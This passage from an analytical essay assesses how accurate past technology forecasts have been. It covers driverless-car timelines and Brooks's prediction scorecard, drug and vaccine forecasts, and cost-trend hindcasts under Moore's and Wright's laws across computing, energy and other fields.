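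Toll roads fit this explanation. Companies bid for the right to build a road and collect its tolls, and a company that expects more traffic can afford to bid more. The winner therefore tends to be the bidder with the highest traffic forecast. Ordinary roads have no such bidding, and their traffic forecasts are close to unbiased.

Forecasts can also come out too high without anyone slanting them. Suppose that ten cities propose railways, each of which would carry 10,000 passengers a day, and that honest forecasters make random errors, so some forecast 8,000 and others 14,000. If the government funds the three railways with the highest forecasts, all three will probably carry fewer passengers than forecast. This effect must account for some of the error in every study of completed projects, because researchers can measure traffic only on railways that were built. But random errors would have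 to be very large to make nine out of ten forecasts too high, by a factor of two on average, so slanting probably matters as well.

Craig and colleagues describe a 1962 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission as designed to sell nuclear plants. They also quote a 1973 plan in which President Nixon promised to end oil imports by 1980. The plan's graph had little or no analysis behind it, and imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

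### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are harder to forecast than railways because forecasters have to guess when the technology will work as well as how many people will use it. Many of the early predicted dates came from people building the cars. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, said his eldest son could get a driving licence in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. In 2016 Ford said it would have large numbers of fully autonomous cars in commercial taxi service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

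None of these came true on time. In 2022, Ford closed Argo AI, the company it had funded to develop its system. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city. GM suspended the service in late 2023, after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian, and disbanded Cruise a year later. Brooks writes that Tesla's taxis in mid-2026 still had a human driver on board or in a car following behind.

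Waymo, which grew out of the project that Urmson led, ran driverless taxis in five major American cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. Zoox, owned by Amazon, ran smaller services in two. Growth has brought new problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars blocked junctions because they asked remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights and the requests piled up. In May 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after several safety incidents, but Brooks still expects it to reach ten cities that year.

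The companies' forecasts were wrong about dates by at least five years, and by more in Tesla's case, but right that somebody would build a working service.

### The Brooks scorecard

Brooks published his 2018 predictions partly in reaction to claims like these, and has graded them every year since. Most of his dates are "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, and a few are "by" a given year. He labels some events "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. The table shows a selection.

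| Prediction | Not before | By | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | – | Five in 2025, ten planned for 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | – | Would need five times as many cities in 2027 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area | 2027 | 2031 | No city has done so |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | – | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
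| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | – | No reliable demonstration of even one task |
| People reach orbit on an American rocket again | 2019 | 2021 | Happened in 2020 |
| Suborbital tourist flights more than once a week | 2022 | 2026 | Both companies have paused flights |
| Regular tourist flights to orbit | 2027 | – | Occasional flights only |

Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 thought them very pessimistic. His record is impressive next to the companies' promises, but the form of his predictions helps him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, and it still counts as accurate if the event comes ten years late or never. Of his 18 predictions about cars, 17 give only an earliest date or say "not in my lifetime". His predictions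 with a "by" date are a better test, and they have done less well. The tourist flights won't be weekly in 2026, and Brooks says that his hope of a ban on human drivers somewhere by 2031 is in grave danger.

Still, Brooks's dates weren't trivially safe. He predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten cities no earlier than 2025, and they look likely to do so in 2026. A very cautious forecaster would have said 2035 and been just as "accurate", but much less useful. Brooks's date was only about a year too early, which is good foresight over eight years.

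One of Brooks's predictions arguably proved too pessimistic. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024, and most passengers would probably say it fits that description. Brooks still treats the prediction as open. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" for achievements that look like what he said would take much longer but depend on hidden human help. His position is defensible, since Waymo's cars do get help. However, he now counts remotely assisted taxis in his 50-city prediction, which makes that prediction easier to disprove. By the same definition, the 2032 prediction would have missed by about eight years.

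Electric car sales depended much more on politics. In the United States, they rose to a record 10.5% of the market in the third quarter of 2025 as buyers hurried to use subsidies the government was about to withdraw, and then fell. Brooks thinks even his earliest date for a 30% share, 2027, was probably wildly optimistic. In China, electric cars made up nearly half of new car sales in 2024, according to the IEA. The engineering was the same in both countries, so a forecast accurate for both would have had to predict what each government would do.

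At the end of 2025 Blue Origin planned to expand its suborbital spaceflights from one launch site to three, and Brooks saw a small chance that weekly flights would start on time. In January 2026, after NASA's new administrator unexpectedly kept open a competition that SpaceX had seemed sure to win, the company paused the flights for two years to concentrate on landing astronauts on the Moon.

Brooks's largest error in spaceflight was to make no prediction about SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he wrote in 2018 and 582 times by January 2026, and Brooks says he certainly didn't foresee that volume. He also expected too much of Starship, the company's next rocket. He had allowed for it to land cargo on Mars as early as 2026, but by that January it had not reached orbit.

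## Medical forecasts against approvals and clinical use

Medical forecasts can also be checked against dated records, such as published trial results and drug approvals by regulators like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). These records are useful because panels have disagreed about how many medical forecasts came true. Albright's judges found that half or fewer of the health items on the 1967 list had come true, while Japan's panels rated about four-fifths of their medical topics at least partly realised.

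A new treatment usually starts as a laboratory finding, which researchers test in cells and animals. If the results are good, a company or university tests it in people. Phase 1 trials check safety in a small group, and phase 2 trials look for signs that the treatment works and for the right dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, usually assigned at random. The regulator then decides whether to approve it. After approval, doctors still have to prescribe it and somebody has to pay for it.

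A forecast can fail at any of these points. An effect in mice may not appear in people, or phase 1 may reveal a dangerous side effect. A drug may work, but no better than an older one. Some failures have little to do with biology, as when a company runs out of money, a regulator asks for more data, or insurers refuse to pay.

### How often drugs fail

Most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020*, a 2021 report by the American biotechnology trade association BIO and two research firms, put the chance of approval for a drug entering phase 1 at 7.9%. The chance ranged from 3.6% for urology to 23.9% for blood disorders, and was 5.3% for cancer. Phase 2 had the lowest success rate, at about 29%. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019) counted differently and got 13.8% for drugs between 2000 and 2015, but they also found that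 cancer drugs did much worse than average.

Success rates for vaccines also vary widely, depending on the vaccine's complexity. *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (McDonnell, Van Exan and colleagues, 2020) lists historical success rates for each trial phase. Multiplying them gives a simple vaccine about a 22% chance of getting from the start of phase 1 to the end of phase 3, and a complex vaccine about 6%.

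These high failure rates don't mean that drugs are hard to forecast. On BIO's figures, someone who predicted that every drug entering phase 1 would fail would be right 92% of the time without knowing any medicine. Forecasting skill means telling the few successes from the many failures, or giving probabilities that turn out to be about right, and failure rates don't measure either.

Failure rates matter for forecasts of dates. During phase 2, most drug companies start to discuss when they might get a licence, according to a study of the industry's licensing predictions (Doos and colleagues, 2016). BIO's figures show that only about 15% of the drugs that enter phase 2 win approval, so most dates predicted at that point are for drugs that are never licensed. A study that compares predicted with actual licensing dates has to leave those drugs out, which makes companies look better at forecasting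 than they are.

Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Someone in 1980 who assumed constant productivity until 2000 would have expected a given budget to produce nearly five times as many new drugs as it did. But the decline was fairly steady, so measuring it would have helped forecasters predict the number of new drugs, though not which diseases they would treat.

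### Promising laboratory findings

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2003), in *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, searched six leading science journals from 1979 to 1983 and found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They then checked what had become of each finding by October 2002.

| Outcome by October 2002 | Findings | Share of the 101 |
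|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one randomised trial with a favourable result | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Used extensively for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

The hit rate could therefore be 27%, 5% or 1%, depending on whether a promised treatment counts as a success when it is properly tested, licensed by a regulator or widely used by doctors. Only about a quarter of the 19 findings with a favourable trial led to a licence.

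The 5% mostly reflects how rarely early research becomes medicine. It doesn't measure the accuracy of biomedical scientists' forecasts, because their articles gave no dates or probabilities. A scientist who writes that a finding could lead to a new treatment may privately think the chance is one in twenty, and would then be well calibrated. To measure skill, the study would have needed a comparison group of articles from the same journals that made no such promise. The promises would have been informative if only 1% of those articles had led to a licensed treatment, but not if 5% had.

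The results could still improve forecasts. If researchers had not published a human study of a finding within 10 to 12 years, they were unlikely to do so later, so a forecaster could reasonably give up on it by then. Industry involvement was the best predictor of progress to human trials. When at least one of a paper's authors worked for a company, trials came about eight times as fast, though the 95% confidence interval runs from three to 19 times.

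In *Materializing research promises*, a commentary on the study, Ioannidis (2004) suggests that companies seldom develop research unless they have taken part in it from the start. If so, some findings failed for lack of a sponsor. But companies may also be good at choosing findings that will work, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Ioannidis also thinks that laboratory scientists of the time oversimplified disease by studying one or a few biological pathways, when most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. That would make their promises too optimistic even with unlimited funding.

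### Early-warning services

Many countries run early-warning services that watch drugs and devices in development and flag those likely to matter, so that health services can budget for them and train staff. These forecasts look only a few years ahead, at products that already exist in some form, so they should be much easier to make than predictions based on a laboratory finding.

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated Britain's main service, the National Horizon Scanning Centre, as if it were a diagnostic test. The centre's sensitivity, the share of technologies with a significant impact that it had correctly identified, was 71%. Experts judged the impact three to five years after the prediction.

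Sensitivity is unusually valuable because it accounts for technologies that nobody predicted, which most of the hit rates in earlier sections ignore. But it is not enough on its own, because a service that flagged everything would score 100%. As an invented example, suppose that ten of every hundred new technologies prove important. A service with a sensitivity of 70% flags seven of them. If it also flags 30% of the other 90, it issues 27 false alarms, and only about one in five of its warnings is right. A health service might accept that, since preparing for a drug that disappoints usually costs less than being unprepared for one that succeeds.

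The study measures skill more directly than a success rate does, but its standard of truth was expert opinion, which Simpson and colleagues call imperfect. All five researchers also worked at the University of Birmingham, where the centre was based.

In the United States, the nonprofit ECRI Institute forecasts the cost, use and spread of new medical technologies. *Case studies on forecasting for innovative technologies* (Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein, 2015) compared twenty of ECRI's predictions from 2007 to 2010 with its revised forecasts from 2013 and 2014, and found five inaccurate. The predictions covered four technologies: single-room proton beam therapy for cancer, digital breast tomosynthesis (a three-dimensional form of mammography), heart valve replacement through a catheter, and robot-assisted cancer surgery.

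The 75% accuracy of the ECRI predictions is hard to compare with the 5% for laboratory findings, because ECRI was forecasting technologies that already worked, over four to seven years. The study checked ECRI's earlier forecasts against its later ones, not directly against what hospitals had done, so a mistake made in both would not show up. Lerner was ECRI's president at the time. All five errors were in forecasts for two of the four technologies, those with more factors that could change quickly, so the study has closer to four independent cases than twenty. It gives reasonable support to Lerner and colleagues' advice to revise forecasts often, but it can't establish a hit rate for medical forecasts.

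A much larger set of medical forecasts can be scored. Doos, Packer and colleagues (*Past speculations of the future*, 2016) searched for studies that had forecast health technologies 3 to 20 years ahead, and found 15 that explained their methods and listed the technologies. Thirteen of the 15 relied on experts, alone or with other methods such as literature searches. Two used more complex tools such as scenarios.

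The same team's follow-up, *Past speculations of future health technologies* (2017), sorted the 685 technologies in these studies that had a health use. Only 12% were drugs, compared with 19% for diagnostic and imaging tests, 14% for devices and biomaterials, and 13% for health care information technology. Success rates for new drugs are therefore a poor guide to most medical forecasts, and a fair number of medical forecasts are about computing. The forecasts looked an average of 11.6 years ahead.

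Both papers recommend checking whether the predictions came true. The earlier one also raises the question of whether accuracy depends on the forecasting method or the type of technology. Scoring the 685 predictions would be the most useful next step for comparing medicine with other fields, especially if the scorers separated drugs from software.

### Trial results and drug sales

Predicting a particular trial's result is a clearer test of skill, since the question is precise and the answer arrives within a few years. An international group of 137 cancer specialists made such predictions for five randomised trials then under way, each estimating the probability that the trials in their own speciality would meet their main goal.

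Their Brier scores measure how close the probabilities were to the outcomes. The score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the trial succeeds and 0.49 if it fails.

| Forecaster | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Random probabilities | 0.33 |
| Individual specialists | 0.29 |
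| Average of the specialists' forecasts | 0.25 |
| 50% for every trial | 0.25 |
| Algorithm trained on past success rates | 0.19 |

The specialists' forecasts were only a little better than random numbers and worse than always saying 50%. Their average forecast of 34% was close to the actual success rate of 40% (two of the five trials), but they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Given one successful and one failed trial, a specialist gave the successful one the higher probability about 52% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. Averaging the specialists' forecasts lowered this figure to 43%.

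With only five trials, one different result could have changed these scores considerably. The test was also harder than most technology forecasts. Doctors are supposed to run a randomised trial only when they don't know which treatment is better, so the questions had no obvious answers, whereas Kahn and Wiener's list was full of things they thought very likely. Computing forecasters might also do badly if they had to predict only experiments whose results their colleagues thought could go either way.

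In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked trial leaders for the chance that their own trial would meet its main goal, recruit enough patients and finish on time. The 740 who replied, about one in six of those asked, were too optimistic. The most confident leaders may have been more willing to reply, but the result agrees with Tichy's finding that top experts tend to be too optimistic about their own fields.

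Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013), in *Pharmaceutical forecasting*, found that more than 60% of financial analysts' consensus forecasts of a drug's peak sales were too high or too low by over 40%. Drug failures can't explain these errors, because sales forecasts can be compared with revenue only for drugs that reach the market. The analysts had to guess how many doctors would prescribe the drug, what insurers would pay and which rivals would appear.

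Whether 40% is a large error depends on the purpose. An error that size could ruin a company that had borrowed to build a factory. But Funk sorted the *Technology Review* picks into sales bands that were mostly several times wider than that, so a forecast that was off by 40% would often have fallen in the right band.

### When COVID-19 vaccines would arrive

Medical forecasts are usually too optimistic, and the COVID-19 vaccines are the main counterexample. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu (2022), in *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing*, surveyed 10 experts in vaccines and related subjects and 11 people from the top 1% of forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus, monthly from June to September 2020. Each participant gave a probability distribution over possible dates, and the researchers averaged the distributions. McDonnell and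 colleagues interviewed 16 vaccine experts and fed their answers into a model that simulated the progress of all the vaccines in development. The table gives the median forecasts, which are from McAndrew and colleagues unless marked.

| Event | Forecast made | Median forecast | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treatment improves survival | June 2020 | March 2021 | July 2020 |
| A vaccine is at least 70% effective | June 2020 | August 2021 | December 2020 |
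| US or EU approval, by any route | June 2020 | May 2021 | December 2020 |
| US or EU approval, by any route | July 2020 | April 2021 | December 2020 |
| US emergency authorisation | August 2020 | February 2021 | December 2020 |
| US emergency authorisation | September 2020 | January 2021 | December 2020 |
| Full US approval | August 2020 | July 2021 | August 2021 |
| Full US approval | September 2020 | October 2021 | August 2021 |
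| Approval by a leading regulator, excluding emergency use (McDonnell) | October 2020 | April 2021 | December 2020 |

The June and July forecasts of approval were hits under a deadline rule but misses under the 30% rule, because the vaccines came four to five months early and the window was only about three months.

In June, McAndrew's group gave an 80% chance that approval would come between November 2020 and August 2022, so December 2020 was early but within the range. McDonnell's model did worse, with a less than 2% chance of approval in 2020. That estimate counted conditional approvals but not emergency ones, but the European Union granted a conditional approval on 21 December.

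*Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) reports the best, earliest and latest estimates of another group of 28 vaccine experts, mostly Canadian, surveyed in late June 2020. Their forecasts were also too late. They generally thought that a vaccine would be open to the general public in the summer of 2021 at best, and that it might take until 2022. Every American adult was eligible by late April 2021. The median expert also saw a 40% chance that the first large North American trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked, but the trial showed very clearly that it did. McDonnell and colleagues rightly warned that governments and companies had strong incentives to report progress, but US officials, who had promised a vaccine by early 2021, were closer on the date.

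One reason for the caution was how long past vaccines had taken. McDonnell and colleagues list historical durations that add up to more than nine years for a simple vaccine and nearly 13 for a complex one, before regulatory review. They showed their experts these figures before asking for estimates, on the theory that people do better adjusting a number than inventing one. The experts' most likely times for each stage were much shorter, adding up to 27 months including review. The real process took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, slightly less than the 12-month sum of the experts' best-case times.

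Adding up the stages overstates the time, because companies overlapped them. Governments ordered doses in advance, so companies could start large trials and production before they knew whether a vaccine worked. The experts knew this, and McDonnell's model assumed that companies had started preparing to manufacture in March 2020. It still projected that the world would take until late 2021 or early 2022 to make enough vaccine for its 50 million health workers. By early February 2021, countries had given about 100 million doses, enough for two per health worker.

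The forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. In August 2020 McAndrew's group gave a median forecast of 50% efficacy for a vaccine with emergency authorisation, and the first one reached 95%. This probably made their date forecasts less accurate too, because a vaccine trial has to wait until enough participants fall ill, and a very effective vaccine gives a clear result after fewer cases than a mediocre one. The experts favoured established methods, especially vaccines made from pieces of viral protein, but the first two vaccines the FDA authorised used messenger RNA, which no approved vaccine had used before.

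The forecasters' dates for full FDA approval, the ordinary procedure, were off by only one or two months. They seem to have understood the normal process well but underestimated how much the emergency would change it. They were also right that some vaccine would succeed. McDonnell's experts gave a well-funded candidate about a 24% chance of passing all three trial phases. With ten such candidates, the chance of at least one success would be 94% if their results were independent. The actual candidates weren't independent, but there were more than 200 of them, and the model's estimated chance of no approval by September 2023 was less than 1%.

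These forecasts all concern one disease and largely the same few trials, so they are close to a single case. McDonnell's experts also rated COVID-19 an easier target than average, with a difficulty of 3.5 out of 10, and much easier than HIV. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than four decades later, no regulator has approved one.

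## Cost and performance trends tested on past data

The hit rates above depend partly on what people chose to forecast and who scored the results. A numerical rule avoids both problems because anyone can apply it to old data for any technology and compare its predictions with what happened. Several groups have run these tests, called hindcasts, on dozens of technologies, so we can check whether computing is easier to forecast when we apply the same rule to every field.

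### Two rules for falling costs

The first rule generalises an observation by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In its general form, Moore's law says that the cost of one unit of a technology, after inflation, falls by the same percentage every year. If the cost is p₀ today, then after t years it will be

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt),

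where μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the cost. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

The second rule comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve, the cost of a product falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. If that percentage is 20% and a product costs $100 when manufacturers have made a million units, it will cost $80 at two million and $64 at four million.

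Under Wright's law a government can bring the cost down sooner by buying more, whereas under Moore's law the cost falls over time whatever anyone does. But the two rules often give the same forecast, as the engineer Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year, and extending the past trend under Moore's law gives the same rate.

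### The first large test

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each technology's data covered 10 to 39 years. For each past year, they fitted each rule to the earlier data only, forecast the cost in every later year, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual costs.

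Besides the two standard rules, they tested a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule in which cost depends on annual production, and two rules that combined others. They dropped the combination of Moore's and Wright's laws because it fitted past costs well but forecast later ones badly, probably because it had fitted random variation in the data.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

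The forecasts were most accurate for products such as beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium, whose costs fell by no more than about 3% a year, and less accurate for computers. When a cost hardly changes, a forecast can't miss it by a large percentage.

Nagy and colleagues found that most of the technologies they studied improved roughly exponentially, and that computing differed only in improving faster. They therefore disagree with Bill Gates's view that exponential improvement is rare and that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model". Jessika Trancik, one of the team, told MIT News that many energy technologies had also improved exponentially for long periods.

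In every field, errors were larger for forecasts further into the future. Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five either way.

### Cost as a random walk

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year's value is last year's value plus a constant and a random shock:

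y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the technology's volatility. Shocks have a permanent effect in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the cost by 20% one year, the next forecast starts from the higher cost and doesn't return to the earlier trend line.

Nobody knows the true drift, so the forecaster estimates it as the average yearly change over the last m years. Only the first and last values matter for this average, because the changes in between add up to the difference between them. The forecast for τ years ahead is today's value plus τ times the estimated drift. The expected squared error is

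K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the estimated drift is exactly right. The second, τ²/m, comes from error in the estimated drift, which recurs in every year of the forecast. For a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the trend. Solar panels had a volatility of about 0.15, so the typical error would be 0.15 × √30, or 0.82 in logarithms, a factor of about 2.3. With 33 years of data, the factor falls to about 1.7.

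Real shocks also tend to persist, so a bad year is often followed by another. Without an adjustment for this, the formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the adjustment to match the errors they were trying to explain, so the fit is weaker evidence than if they had set the strength in advance. It is still some evidence, because they used a single value for all technologies and horizons, and one value could have failed to fit them all.

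The study tested the model on the 53 technologies, out of an initial 66, whose costs had clearly fallen. It made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, using only five years of data for each, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Many of these overlap, since a forecast from 1980 to 1990 shares most of its years with one from 1981 to 1991. To allow for this, the study compared the real errors with errors from simulated datasets that had the same structure.

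The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the model predicted. Forecasts also improved as the history they were based on grew from 4 to 16 years. This suggests the trends were fairly stable, because if they had changed often, adding older data would eventually have made forecasts worse. At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

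Farmer and Lafond also used the model, with data up to 2013, to estimate that there was about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. They contrast this with experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs, which were too low by a factor of roughly three for several decades.

### Computing hardware against other fields

If the same random process describes every technology, fields differ only in their drift and volatility. The table groups the 53 technologies by the paper's labels and gives the median drift and volatility for each group. The last two columns use the simple error formula to estimate the error of a ten-year forecast based on five years of data. The error in years is the error in the logarithm of cost divided by the drift.

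| Group | Kept | Dropped | Drift | Volatility | Typical ten-year error in cost | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 4 | 0 | −0.48 | 0.31 | 5-fold | 3.5 |
| Energy | 4 | 6 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 1.4-fold | 5.5 |
| Chemicals and metals | 39 | 4 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 1.5-fold | 5.5 |
| Consumer goods | 3 | 1 | −0.07 | 0.05 | 1.3-fold | 4 |
| Food | 2 | 2 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 1.2-fold | 8 |
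| DNA sequencing | 1 | 0 | −0.84 | 0.83 | 95-fold | 5.5 |

Computing hardware costs are much harder to predict than energy or chemical costs. They tend to fall by about 38% a year, but their volatility is four or five times as high. A typical ten-year forecast would be wrong by a factor of five, compared with about one and a half for chemicals. Across all 53 technologies, volatility rose almost in proportion to the rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this, but they suggest that research with larger potential gains may carry more risk, or that faster improvement magnifies fluctuations.

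Computing is somewhat easier to predict by date. At this rate, hardware becomes more than 100 times cheaper in ten years, so a fivefold error in cost equals only about three and a half years of progress. The same calculation gives five and a half years for energy and chemicals. Persistent shocks would raise all these errors by roughly 30% to 40% but would not change the order of the fields.

Most of the studies above scored whether and when events happened, which favours computing. The advantage is modest and comes only from transistors, memory chips (DRAM), hard disks and laser diodes. Eleven of the 39 chemicals and metals had less volatility (variation in the rate of cost change) relative to their drift (the average rate) than DRAM did. DNA sequencing got cheaper even faster than the hardware, but its costs changed so erratically that its expected timing error is no smaller than that of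 chemicals. Faster improvement makes dates easier to forecast only if volatility grows more slowly than drift.

Computing trends can also change pace. According to *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first, then every 18 months, and then every two years. Once the pace had slowed to every two years, a ten-year forecast that still assumed yearly doubling would have predicted a 1,024-fold increase, when the actual increase would have been 32-fold.

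### Experience curves

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared Wright's law with Moore's on 51 of the same technologies. It used a version of Wright's law in which each year's change in cost depends on that year's growth in cumulative production. Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, although it uses more information. When one law forecast a technology badly, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction.

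Cumulative production grows very smoothly. Annual output may vary widely, but each year adds only a little to the total ever made, so the total rises at a nearly constant rate and is about as useful for forecasting as the year itself. Wright's law could clearly beat Moore's only if the growth of cumulative production varied a lot, and in most of these series it didn't.

The test also favours Wright's law because Lafond and colleagues gave it the actual future production. A real forecaster would have to forecast production too, which can be harder than forecasting the cost. *How predictable is technological progress?* extended the past growth of solar energy and projected that it would supply 20% of the world's energy use by 2027. The panels installed by the end of 2025 can generate roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and a much smaller share of its energy, so that forecast will be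 far too high. The official projections were too low.

The test's parameters help explain why computing improves so quickly. The table uses them to split the yearly fall in cost into the fall per doubling and the time each doubling took.

| Technology | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production | Years per doubling | Fall in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 47% | 1.1 | 45% |
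| Transistors | 44% | 1.2 | 39% |
| DRAM | 38% | 1.1 | 36% |
| Solar panels | 23% | 2.2 | 11% |
| Ethylene | 31% | 6 | 6% |
| Geothermal electricity | 47% | 13 | 5% |
| Danish wind turbines | 5% | 1.9 | 4% |

The cost of geothermal electricity fell as much with each doubling of cumulative production as the cost of hard disks did, but hard disk production doubled about twelve times as often. So computing got cheaper quickly partly because people bought more of it so quickly. People kept finding new uses for cheap transistors, whereas a country needs only a limited amount of ethylene.

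Estimates of how much costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production are less reliable for slow-growing products. Few data series go back to the first unit made, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate earlier production, and the slower a product's growth, the larger that estimate. For milk, this gives an implausible 83% fall per doubling. It is also uncertain how far production causes costs to fall, since lower costs may also increase production by raising sales. This matters less for a forecast that extends both trends, but a government that subsidises a technology to make it cheaper is relying on production to cause the fall.

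### Newer tests

Researchers haven't since agreed on a better rule. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extended trends numerically. Growth curves and methods like those above remained popular, and some recent studies combined them with machine learning. Tsai and colleagues say more evidence is needed to tell whether the combined methods are better.

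*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) checks Wright's-law forecasts of turbine costs against data that the model had not used. It tests the whole range of each forecast. If the ranges are right, 30% of actual costs should fall below the forecast's 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. More of the actual costs fell below these levels than expected, so turbines seem to have been somewhat cheaper than forecast.

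To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers simulated 500 cost histories assuming the model was true. The real data fell within the 95% range of the simulations, so the model passed. A second version of the model, based on local rather than global experience, passed too. The test therefore supports experience curves in general but doesn't show whether a country's costs depend on its own turbines or on the world's. It covers only energy, so it doesn't help compare energy with computing.

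### From costs to dates

Most forecasts on lists like Kahn and Wiener's are event forecasts. To get from a performance trend to an event, the forecaster also has to judge how good the technology must be before people will use it, whether that means a lighter battery for an aircraft or a higher score on an AI benchmark. Suppose the trend is exactly right, but the forecaster misjudges the performance needed by a factor F. If the technology improves by a fraction g each year, the date is wrong by

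ln F / ln(1 + g) years.

The next table shows this calculation for a factor of two. It also gives the largest misjudgement that would still let a forecast made 20 years ahead count as a hit. The 30% rule allows such a forecast an error of six years either way.

| Yearly improvement | Error in the date if the need is misjudged by a factor of two | Largest misjudgement that still scores a hit |
|---|---|---|
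| 40% | 2 years | 7.5-fold |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.8-fold |
| 3% | 23 years | 1.2-fold |

The same uncertainty about what users need therefore causes much larger errors in forecasts for a slowly improving engine than for a chip.

We can combine this with the random-walk errors to estimate the expected gap in hit rates between hardware and energy. We consider ten-year forecasts made from five years of data, and count a hit if the event comes within three years of the forecast date. We also assume that forecasters in both fields typically misjudge the performance needed by a factor of two. With the median drift and volatility of hardware, the typical timing error is about four years, and roughly 57% of forecasts would be hits. With those of energy, the typical error is about 13 years, and 19% would be hits. Persistent shocks would lower these hit rates to around 45% and 17%.

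Computing forecasts could therefore be hits two or three times as often as energy forecasts even if the forecasters' judgement were equally good. Albright's panel found a gap of about two to one between computing and the other fields, although it didn't use this window. The factor of two assumed for misjudgement is a guess, and a smaller one would shrink the gap. With no misjudgement, the simple formula gives hit rates of about 61% for hardware and 42% for energy.

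### Technologies without a price series

All these tests leave out technologies that never sold, such as the human hibernation that Kahn and Wiener forecast. The dataset of Nagy and colleagues includes only technologies with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures, which excludes products that failed in the laboratory or disappeared after three years on the market. The results therefore show how costs fall once a technology has found buyers, but can't be used to predict whether it will find any.

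Farmer and Lafond then removed the 13 technologies without a clear fall in cost, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. They decided using each full series, which a forecaster partway through it wouldn't have had. This improved the results for energy much more than for computing. They removed none of the four hardware series but six of the ten energy series: crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants, Brazilian ethanol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year over its series.

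With the dropped series included, the median energy technology has a drift of −0.04 and a volatility of about 0.1, and its typical ten-year timing error grows from five and a half years to about 14. No trend supports a forecast date for cheaper crude oil or nuclear electricity. Coal is similar, as Farmer and Lafond report that its inflation-adjusted price has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. Assuming that such prices will stay about the same gives a decent rough forecast, but a forecast that the price of coal will halve by a given year is close to a gamble.

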